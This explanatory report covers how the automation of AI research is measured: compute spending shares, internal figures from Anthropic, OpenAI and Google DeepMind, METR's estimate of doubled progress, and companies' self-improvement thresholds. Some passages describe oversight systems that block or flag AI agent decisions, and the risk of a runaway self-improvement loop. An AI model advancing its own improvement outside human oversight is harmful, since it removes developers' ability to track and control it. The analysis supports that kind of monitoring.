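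Research spending can also jump without a feedback loop, for example because of rivalry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes recursive self-improvement to be the company's core business plan and reads the filing as arguing that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. A company that believes this will spend heavily on research whether or not AI has started to speed it up. Training a new generation of models can also cause a jump. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that Anthropic may have increased training compute unusually sharply for Claude Mythos Preview, whose price implied a model about five times larger than the one before. Such a run raises research compute for a few months, but the company can't keep increasing it at that rate. A third cause is that chips arrive in large batches. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic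 had agreed to rent a whole data centre from the AI company xAI, and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year. That is up to $3.75 billion a quarter, more than Anthropic's entire compute bill for the first three months of 2026. If the chips arrive before there are enough customers to use them, the company can use them for experiments, and the research share of compute will rise until demand catches up.

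## What the laboratories report from inside

A company's accounts show what it paid for compute, but the records of how it used that compute stay inside the company. Public tests of AI models can't replace those records. In CORE-Bench, for example, a model has to reproduce a published paper's results using its code and data. Anthropic notes that AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later, but argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up AI development. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all released some of that evidence.

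### Fourteen proposed metrics

In March 2026, before these releases, Chan and colleagues proposed fourteen metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Some come from experiments, such as giving the same research tasks to AI systems, people and mixed teams. Others come from staff surveys, from software that records how researchers spend their time, or from lists of what AI agents may do without a person's approval. Two metrics concern spending. Metric 12 is how a company divides its compute among its activities, and metric 13 is the capital share of research spending.

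| | Metric 12: distribution of compute | Metric 13: capital share |
|---|---|---|
| What the company reports | Calculations used for each activity | Compute as a percentage of research spending |
| Expected effect of automation | A shift towards internal inference | A rise |
| Feasibility | Moderate to high | High |
| Secrecy concern | High | Moderate |

Chan and colleagues think companies could report metrics 12 and 13 without much trouble. Companies already track compute closely to control costs, and a large pretraining run needs months of planning and its own reserved hardware. The harder part of metric 12 is working out what each job was for. One program could label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster of chips, and another could label the logs of internal agents. For metric 13, companies need only the figures they already collect for budgets and taxes.

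Better efficiency can hide a change in metric 12. If a company halves the compute an agent needs for an hour of work and then runs twice as many agents, the compute it uses for internal inference stays the same. Companies also organise research differently, so the same work may count as an experiment at one company and as training at another.

Companies have good reasons to keep secret how they divide their compute, because it would show rivals how much they have and how productively they use it. Many stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024, although the European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments collect both metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect secrets but make a warning much harder to detect. If five equally large companies each used 10% of their research compute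 for internal inference and one raised its share to 30%, the industry's share would rise only to 14%.

Chan and colleagues warn that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so they want companies to combine several. For example, Metric 12 can show whether a rise in the capital share came from inference or training. Headcount might also help, since a company that needs fewer researchers has probably automated some of their work. But people can become more valuable while a few tasks still depend on them, so headcount may stay high or even grow until automation is nearly complete. Anthropic could therefore be automating rapidly even though its pay bill nearly quadrupled in nine months.

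A company with a very high capital share may still depend on a lot of human labour, because its spending on chips also pays the people who design, make and install them. Chan and colleagues mention a broader ratio, the network-adjusted capital share, that would count human labour anywhere in the supply chain. This ratio matters less for a software feedback loop, which can run on existing chips.

### Anthropic's 26% and 12%

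On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute.

To find out how much research AI performs, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model graded the results on Epoch AI's scale. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of the work by August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

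The 26% figure made headlines, including Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. But Claude collaborated without leading on at least another 64%, so the result depends heavily on where the grader set the boundary between collaborating and leading. If the grader had rated one in ten of those collaborative tasks a level higher, Claude would have led 32% of the work.

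The steps in the scale may also make the rise since February look more sudden than it was. If AI's contribution to many similar tasks grows gradually, they can all move up a step within a few months. For the same reason, Claude could soon lead more than half of the work without any sudden improvement in the model.

Anthropic measured compute over a single week, from 13 to 20 July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, AI-driven work used about 12% of the company's research compute and safety work about 6%. Accounts of the release disagree about what the 12% is a share of, so comparing it with the 26% makes sense only if EconoTimes is right. In that case, both compute figures are shares of research compute, and neither shows how much compute went to customers.

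Claude led 26% of the research work in August, and the work it led used 12% of research compute in July. If every task counts equally towards the 26%, the average task Claude led used about 39% as much compute as the average task it didn't lead. A steady rise since February would put Claude's share of the work at roughly 22% in mid-July, and the ratio would then be 48%. Either ratio would fit a company where Claude leads much of the coding and analysis while people direct the large training runs.

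A single decision about who leads a training run could greatly change the compute figure. If one run used 20% of research compute and Anthropic reclassified it as AI-led, the AI-led share of research compute would rise from 12% to 32%, but the AI-led share of tasks would hardly change. Such cases may arise soon. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents can already do much of the work of monitoring runs. If an agent watches a run day and night and fixes most of the faults, it isn't obvious whether the agent or the person who approved the run is leading it.

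Research compute use also varies too much for a week to be a reliable sample. Suppose AI-led work normally uses 12 of the company's 100 units of compute, and the company adds a human-directed training run that uses another 100. The AI-led share drops to 6% until the run ends, although Claude is doing as much as before. The July figure could therefore be unusually high or low, and one week can't show whether the share is rising.

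Safety research that doesn't make models more capable arguably doesn't belong in a measure of self-improvement. Excluding the 6% that goes to safety would lower the research share of compute only slightly, for example from 57%, the rough estimate for Anthropic's third quarter, to 54%. IT之家 also reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't measure the company's whole effort on safety.

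Anthropic's oversight figures give some idea of how much its agents do. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August and found that an automatic system had blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. These counts can't replace a measure of compute, because some decisions use far more of it than others.

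The share of work that Claude led grew from almost nothing to a quarter. Rough estimates from Anthropic's accounts suggest that the share of its compute used for research showed no similar trend over the same period, so someone watching only the compute share would have missed the change.

### What OpenAI's researchers spend on agents

OpenAI has published a longer series of figures. Its *how agents are transforming work* reported that the median research staff member using Codex, its coding agent, produced 56 times as much output with it in June 2026 as in November 2025. On 6 September, OpenAI first put a price on its researchers' use of agents, in *Research acceleration* (2026). It updated the figures on 18 November in a second report with the same main title.

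| Agent use per researcher per day | Mid-August 2026 | November report |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | $2,400 |
| Top tenth | Over $7,000 | $23,000 |

The number of agents grew 5.7-fold from May to October, and the share of researchers running 8 to 16 agents rose from 1.4% to 24.1%.

Turning the dollar figures into a share of spending requires several assumptions. First, the median has to become a mean. If the $23,000 is the least that anyone in the top tenth uses, as the $7,000 was in August, then

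mean use ≥ 10% × $23,000 + 40% × $2,400 = $3,260 a day

The 40% are the researchers between the median and the top tenth, each of whom uses at least $2,400. The calculation leaves out whatever the lower half uses, so the true mean must be higher. It could be several times higher if a few researchers use far more than $23,000.

These amounts are at API prices, which customers pay to use the models in their own software. OpenAI's own cost is lower. If its gross margin on this use is the 52% to 67% it expects for the whole company, $3,260 of use costs it about $1,080 to $1,560.

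A hypothetical research staff of 2,000 people, working 250 days a year, would use at least $540 million to $780 million of compute a year through their agents. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half to two-thirds of that goes to research, as the rough estimate for 2025 suggests, the agents would use at least 1.6% to 3.1% of research compute. A staff of 4,000 would double that share. OpenAI's broad definition of "researcher" includes managers and people who build research infrastructure, so outsiders can't estimate the size of the staff by counting only scientists.

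It is easier to tell that agents' share of OpenAI's research compute is rising than to tell how large it is. The same calculation for mid-August gives a minimum of $940 a day, so the minimum grew about 3.5-fold in three months or less. A compute budget that triples every year grows by only about a third in three months. The agents' share therefore probably more than doubled, unless much of the increase came from researchers switching to models with higher prices. But if agents went from 1% to 2% of all the company's compute, nobody outside the company would notice a change in research's share of compute.

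OpenAI's November report also compares agent use with the cost of human labour, which is the closest of its measures to the capital share of research spending. Agent use of $3,260 a day at API prices comes to about $815,000 over a working year, which would be a large salary in most professions. The same use would cost OpenAI about $270,000 to $390,000. Any ratio of agent use to pay leaves out the compute for experiments and training runs, which is most of the compute that research uses.

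In September, OpenAI also compared the time its agents spent running with the time its staff spent working. Until June, agents in its research organisation ran for less time than people worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time is a poor measure of research labour, because an hour in which an agent pursues an approach that fails counts as much as an hour in which it finds a serious bug. The September figures for how many agents a researcher runs at once are daily peaks and include helper agents that other agents start, so a researcher who runs ten agents for a few minutes could count as a heavy user.

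In January, researchers used the agents mostly to write research and infrastructure code. By August, they used them much more for technical help and for monitoring runs, though high-level planning still made up very little of the agents' output. Fewer researchers were asking colleagues for technical help on one of the company's main internal channels, and one team stopped holding its help sessions because attendance had fallen.

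OpenAI's agents still do some kinds of research much better than others. Udinmwen reports that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. OpenAI said in September that on tasks of four to eight hours, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful cases. If the tasks that agents can't do delay the rest, spending on agents could grow very quickly while research speeds up only a little. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind measures such as code and experiments.

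The number of experiments per active experimenter rose along with the use of Codex and reached a record in August. But OpenAI also had far more compute than in 2025, so researchers could have run more experiments even without better agents. To separate the causes, a company would have to hold one fixed, for example by giving some teams more agents but no more chips.

OpenAI's September report also shows how quickly a company can move research compute. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, it allocated 59.2% less compute to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models and 17.2% more to reinforcement learning on other models. The increase offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the compute in the analysis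 and that the total fell by about 2%.

Managers can therefore reassign chips within a week, so the spending share could change very quickly if they moved chips between customers and research. But this shift took place entirely within research. A monthly figure for the research share of compute would have barely changed, even though OpenAI had sharply cut training on some of its most capable models.

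### Google DeepMind's steady progress

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), the company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but Google DeepMind attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

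A steady rate doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI, which could be helping to make up for improvements getting harder to find.

Gemini 4 Argon is a reason to be careful about using spending as a warning sign. Its developer says that more compute helped produce an unusually good model, and that AI had not significantly sped up research. An outsider who saw the extra spending and the high score could easily have concluded that a feedback loop had begun.

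A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different impression. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been using the term loosely. The index may also lag, because it can rise only when a new model is ready to test, while staff may notice much earlier that their work is going faster. Or one of the two statements may be wrong.

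### Comparing the companies' figures

The companies' figures have different denominators and cover different periods.

| Company | Figure | Measured against | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% led by Claude (August) | Research work | Under 1% (February) |
| Anthropic | 12% AI-driven (13–20 July) | Research compute | – |
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays (mid-August) | Each human workday | Under 1 (before June) |
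| OpenAI | $2,400 of agent use (November report) | Median researcher's day | Over $600 (mid-August) |
| Google DeepMind | 12% without human steering (October) | Code changes | – |

None of the figures in the table is a share of all the compute a company uses. The closest to a spending share is Anthropic's AI-led share of research compute, which covers one week. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures aren't comparable, although both companies drew on Epoch AI's work. Anthropic graded tasks by how much AI contributed, while OpenAI used a different Epoch AI scheme to sort its agents' output by type of work. A company where agents write large amounts of code under close supervision would look highly automated on OpenAI's measures and much less so on Anthropic's.

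This evidence is still much better than what outsiders had before. Nobody could have worked out from Anthropic's accounts that Claude led a quarter of its research, or from OpenAI's that its median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day. The laboratories also publish the figures fairly quickly. OpenAI published its mid-August data about three weeks later, and Anthropic released its July compute figures within two months.

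But the companies decide what to count and which results to publish, and their interests could bias the figures in either direction. Chan and colleagues point out that a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention. It might also select impressive results to attract customers, recruits or investors. OpenAI announced in September that it had met its own goal of building an automated research intern, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when it reported the 26%. Both companies had reasons to show rapid progress, though that doesn't make their numbers false.

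The same internal figures can also support very different conclusions about the speed of research. Anthropic's staff reported a gain of about fourfold, and the company estimated that doubling overall AI progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, which would mean about fortyfold. Greenblatt's estimate in the Redwood Research post is only about fivefold. On Greenblatt's view, a company could be close to twice its normal speed while still estimating that it was far from it.

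Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measures like these. The evaluators could check the definitions and the grading, as METR has begun to do with some of the company's other evidence. They would also need the same measurements at regular intervals. If a company publishes only when it chooses, a gap in the figures could mean that nothing has changed, that it has switched to another measure, or that it would rather not publish the latest result.

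## An outside assessment of Anthropic and the dispute over what compute explains

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked inside Anthropic to find out whether AI had sped up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half people working full time. The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz adds that they saw scores for unreleased models and the company's own analyses of how much AI was speeding it up.

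METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, several intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure about it. Readers of the public version therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the main question. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

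Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how its compute was split between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion. The check would have been the first outside look at the company's records of what its compute was used for, though it wouldn't have shown what share went to research.

### An index that rose nearly twice as fast

In findings published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear right answers.

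The main evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Epoch index puts models and tests on one scale, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. Each model has a capability and each test has a difficulty, and a statistical procedure finds the values that best fit the scores:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. With an invented slope of 0.2, a model 10 points above the test should score 88%, one 20 points above should score 98%, and one 30 points above should score 99.8%. The last ten points of capability change the score by less than two percentage points, which a few badly written questions could hide. Scores on Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly in this range, and METR lists that as a weakness of its estimate.

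Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, dprkay (2026) uses a recent trend of about 29 points a year. With a speed-up of 1.9, the earlier trend would have been about 15 points a year.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic optimises more heavily for its internal benchmarks and so scores better on its own index than on Epoch AI's.

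Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9. With only the public models, someone could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued as before. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper line afterwards and found that this also fits quite well, with a slope 1.63 to 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that progress is now about twice as fast but was closer to 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026.

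The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

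Some people doubt that AI was the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a LessWrong thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. These models learn by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Few people credited coding agents for that speed-up, because agents weren't good enough then. Anthropic had no such speed-up in 2024, so its later one could be the same change arriving a year later.

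That would also help explain the 1.4. OpenAI's break falls inside METR's baseline period, so the baseline for all developers was already steeper. METR's finding on training compute counts against the idea that Anthropic simply began spending more on reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic learned to use the same compute much better. Among the staff METR interviewed, two of the eleven quoted researchers named hiring as one of the biggest factors, and a third preferred a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

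### From doubled progress to tenfold researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if METR is right that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

The first step is to separate algorithms, which researchers improve, from training compute, which the company buys. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better algorithms have to provide all the extra progress. If algorithms account for two-thirds of normal progress, as Greenblatt assumes, doubling overall progress means raising their contribution from 2/3 to 5/3 of the old total, so they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If they account for half, they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra gives the same range,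 then widens it to between two and three because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The second step separates researchers' labour from the compute used in their experiments. If the two matter equally, each has an exponent of one-half, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. A speed-up of 2 to 3 times therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

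The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows only about as fast as before. AI's help therefore has to keep growing to hold progress at the new speed. Cotra thinks that after several months the uplift might need to be about tenfold, though it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra's tenfold uplift is the serial kind, in which each researcher gets ten days of work done in one. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about 12 times, but people judge their own speed badly. In a METR trial, open-source programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's researchers have much more practice with much better tools, so their error may be smaller.

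The first two steps magnify any error in METR's estimate. The table below shows the results of these steps for several of METR's figures, assuming that algorithms provide two-thirds of normal progress and that AI caused the whole acceleration.

| Speed of overall progress | Speed of progress in algorithms | Uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (lowest estimate) | 1.15× | 1.3× |
| 1.4× (all developers) | 1.6× | 2.6× |
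| 1.9× (main estimate) | 2.35× | 5.5× |
| 2.9× (highest estimate) | 3.85× | 15× |

METR's public data are compatible with an uplift of 1.3, which would mean that AI is a useful tool, and with an uplift of 15, which would mean that it has changed how research works.

Cotra's squaring also assumes that experiment compute stayed on its old trend. If Anthropic bought more compute in proportion to the uplift, research labor and experiment compute would have grown by the same factor, and the uplift needed would equal the speed of algorithmic progress. For METR's main estimate, the uplift needed would then be 2.35 instead of 5.5.

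### Tadepalli's division of the credit

On 28 November, Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers had become faster would have increased its research compute. In the model he borrows from Greenblatt, a company that can buy compute at a constant price increases its research compute by the same factor as the uplift.

In the earlier example of a fourfold uplift, the uplift alone provides 1.1 doublings in the speed of progress, and the extra compute provides another 0.9. AI therefore accounts for 55% of the doublings and compute for 45%, regardless of the size of the uplift.

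METR attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. Assigning 55% of that share to AI and the rest to research compute gives AI 44% of the total acceleration and research compute 36%, with the remaining 20% still unexplained. Tadepalli's post puts AI's share below 50%, and Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, gives the same 44%, 36% and 20% split.

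METR's finding about training compute doesn't answer this objection, because a company can keep training compute on its old trend while spending much more on experiments. Barlark reports that METR's only other statement on the subject is that it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks that is true because Anthropic can buy more compute. Some of METR's interviews support this view. One researcher described trying ten ideas at once to see which worked, and another said that ideas and compute were now the only bottlenecks.

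The objection is weaker if the company raised research compute by less than the full amount. Let a be labour's exponent, and let c be the number of doublings of research compute for each doubling of uplift. Then

AI's part of the joint credit = a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × c)

The table applies this formula to different assumptions. The last column multiplies the result by METR's 80%.

| Assumption | c | AI's part of the joint credit | AI's part of the whole acceleration |
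|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's main case | 1 | 55% | 44% |
| Slow reallocation (25% of the gap each quarter, for a year) | 0.80 | 60% | 48% |
| Compute 15% dearer with each doubling | 0.73 | 63% | 50% |
| Compute 46% dearer with each doubling | 0.50 | 71% | 57% |
| Compute 2.5 times as dear with each doubling | 0.29 | 81% | 64% |
| Labour's exponent is 0.7 | 1 | 70% | 56% |
| Labour's exponent is 0.33 | 1 | 33% | 26% |

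Tadepalli acknowledges that a constant price is probably unrealistic. According to Barlark, he calculates that AI's share would reach 80%, matching the joint credit in the table, only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. He adds that if labour and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost rises fourfold.

These calculations show that compute probably deserves some credit, but they don't establish that AI's share is below half. A price rise of only about 15% per doubling is enough to bring AI's share back to 50%, and Anthropic did pay well above its usual prices for short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026. But Epoch AI notes that the leading laboratories still use only part of the world's AI compute, so a company with enough money can outbid other users for a while. The cost also includes any sales the company loses by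 moving chips away from customers, and Anthropic's sales were growing very fast.

Slow reallocation makes less difference. AI would earn 80% of the joint credit only if Anthropic had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. That would shock Tadepalli, who expects frontier laboratories to argue over compute every month. OpenAI shifted training compute within a week in August, which shows how fast such a company can move chips it already has. Buying new ones is slower, since Anthropic usually signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead.

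A higher exponent on labour would also increase AI's share of the joint credit. The exponent would need to be at least 0.8 for that share to reach 80%, and Tadepalli considers such an uneven split implausible. Companies seem to spend less on research staff than on research compute, which suggests an exponent below 0.55 and would reduce AI's share further.

Part of this dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought extra compute only because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI caused the whole 80%. METR may have counted it this way, a possibility Tadepalli allows for. But if a government had capped research compute in the example above, AI would have delivered only 1.1 doublings, instead of the two from AI and compute together. Tadepalli's figure is the relevant one for anyone considering such a cap, and he thinks his result strengthens the case for limiting research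 compute.

### Naam's case against a runaway loop

AI could deserve most of the credit without having started a self-sustaining loop. The futurist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case on 27 September, more than a month before METR published. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

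The size of the gap depends heavily on the uplift. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, the loop had to become nearly twice as strong. With Greenblatt's lower estimate of uplift, it would have to become more than five times as strong, which is within Naam's range. The uplift of 10 that Cotra suggests would shrink the gap or close it.

Naam also argues that maintaining the pace of progress takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. Cotra relies on the same effect in the third step but reaches a very different conclusion, that AI must be helping enormously if progress is still twice as fast even as faster research quickly uses up the easy ideas. Cotra warns that naively extrapolating a compounding acceleration would predict superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

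METR's report undercuts Naam's claim that there were no signs of acceleration, at least for Anthropic, but it doesn't refute his main argument. A loop that returns 60% of each improvement would speed up progress for a time without ever running away, and with only one year of index scores, it is hard to tell that apart from a loop that returns 110%. Naam says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and he wants better data.

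### Spending before and after October 2025

This case is the best available test of the spending share because METR gives an approximate date for the acceleration and Anthropic has since published its accounts. The two spending shares in the next table are the earlier estimates, which assume that serving customers cost 25 cents per dollar of revenue and that every employee was a researcher.

| Period | Research share of compute | Capital share of research spending | Research work led by Claude |
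|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 90% | – | – |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 83% | 78% | – |
| **Oct–Dec 2025 (acceleration begins)** | – | – | – |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 65% | – | Under 1% (February) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 48% | 59% | – |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 57% | 77% | 26% (August) |

The research share of compute would have given no warning of the acceleration. It was falling beforehand and kept falling for at least two quarters afterwards. It rose only in the third quarter of 2026, and expensive short-term chips could explain that rise. Anthropic published the third-quarter results on 2 November, three days before METR's report and about a year after the acceleration began.

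The warning would have had to come even earlier than the table suggests, because a company does the research before it trains a better model. Much of the work behind the models of late 2025 took place in the first half of that year or before. On the same estimates, research took about 90% of Anthropic's compute at that time, down from about 98% in 2023. A share that high has almost no room to rise, so the research share is a particularly poor warning for a young company with few customers.

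The capital share fell and then returned to about where it started. There are no earlier values, so nobody can say whether it rose before the acceleration.

Claude led less than 1% of the research work in February 2026, several months after progress had sped up. Either AI was helping a lot while people still led nearly everything, or something else caused the early acceleration. Code output offers some evidence on this. METR's July note on researcher uplift, which gives the views of its author, Thomas Kwa, reports that Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its 2021–2024 level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. The note's simplest model estimates uplift as the square root of these figures, or about 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8.

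Under Greenblatt's exponents, those uplifts would make overall AI progress 1.2 times as fast in late 2025 and 1.5 times as fast by the second quarter of 2026 if research compute stayed on its old trend. If research compute rose in proportion, the figures would be 1.4 and 2.2. This fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and dprkay's guess that the acceleration grew during 2026. All four figures could be too high, because agents may write longer code for the same result. They could also be too low, because they assume that AI helps only with coding.

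Anthropic's accounts can also be used to roughly check Tadepalli's objection, which concerns the amount of research compute rather than its share. In his main case, METR's estimate requires both uplift and research compute to have roughly doubled relative to their old trends. Anthropic's estimated research compute grew 2.1- to 3.1-fold a year from mid-2024 to the third quarter of 2025, so doubling relative to that trend would mean growth of about four- to sixfold over the following year. The estimate for that year is 3.3-fold, and most of the growth came in the last quarter, partly from higher prices. In the three quarters before that, research compute grew at a rate of only 1.8-fold a year, no faster than before.

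The accounts show no surge in research compute of the size Tadepalli's main case requires, which would leave more to be explained by AI or by causes nobody has measured. But this check depends on the cost of serving customers. If that cost fell from 60 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2025 to 25 cents a year later, research compute grew 4.6-fold, as Tadepalli would expect. The estimate also includes final training runs, so outsiders could not have seen whether Anthropic moved compute from those runs to experiments.

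OpenAI provides a second, weaker test. Nostalgebraist claims that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024. If that is right, its research share of compute also fell after a speedup, from an estimated 71–79% in 2024 to 50–67% in 2025. At both companies, better models attracted customers faster than the company expanded its research.

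## Thresholds that have been proposed, and whether outsiders could check them

A measure becomes a warning only when someone decides what level should make people act. AI companies have set such levels mainly for the pace of progress and for what their models can do. Proposals about the spending share are newer and come from people who want to use it to slow AI development.

### Anthropic's threshold for doubled progress

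Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the version in force since 8 July, there are two ways to reach the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Or progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires three things:

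- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.
- Automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or better general productivity.
- If the trend continued, it would probably bring even greater acceleration.

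Doubling here means making two years of ordinary progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a company that normally triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 81-fold. If training compute still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years.

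Comparing progress with the fastest earlier rate, rather than the average, makes the threshold harder to reach. METR estimated that Anthropic's index scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as their average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic's fastest run of three generations was 15% quicker than that average, the scores would be rising only 1.65 times as fast as they did during that run.

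The dispute over compute also affects the condition about automation. On Tadepalli's figures, AI directly accounts for 44% of the acceleration, and the extra research compute that the company buys in response accounts for 36%. Automation clearly caused a substantial part of the doubling if AI is credited with both, but if the compute is counted separately, readers have to decide whether 44% is substantial. Anthropic requires only that the explanation be plausible, however, so a reader could reasonably conclude with either method that the company had met the condition.

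Anthropic revised the threshold in July to exclude cases where AI was helping enormously but overall progress was steady or slowing, because the trend might simply continue. Suppose a company's index has always risen 15 points a year. Good ideas become so hard to find that its researchers alone would now manage only 5 points, but AI brings the total back to 15. The company depends on AI for two-thirds of its progress but is nowhere near the threshold. Google DeepMind, which reports steady progress with AI writing most of its code, could be in this position.

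Anthropic has changed the wording of its threshold for AI research several times. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming hard to rule out the entry-level threshold confidently, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It rewrote the policy later that month. In April it clarified that it meant doubling the rate of progress, not the productivity of researchers, which would be much easier to double. In the July revision, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

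### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI set two levels for self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. The "High" level is a threshold on uplift, which a model reaches if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The "Critical" level requires either an AI research scientist better than any human or a full generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI labelled the first a leading indicator and the second a lagging one.

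Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two levels. One applied when AI had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. The other applied when AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost.

A doubling of pace at both companies could therefore put Anthropic over its threshold but leave OpenAI far below the fivefold pace in its Critical level. None of the three companies' thresholds uses the share of compute that goes to research.

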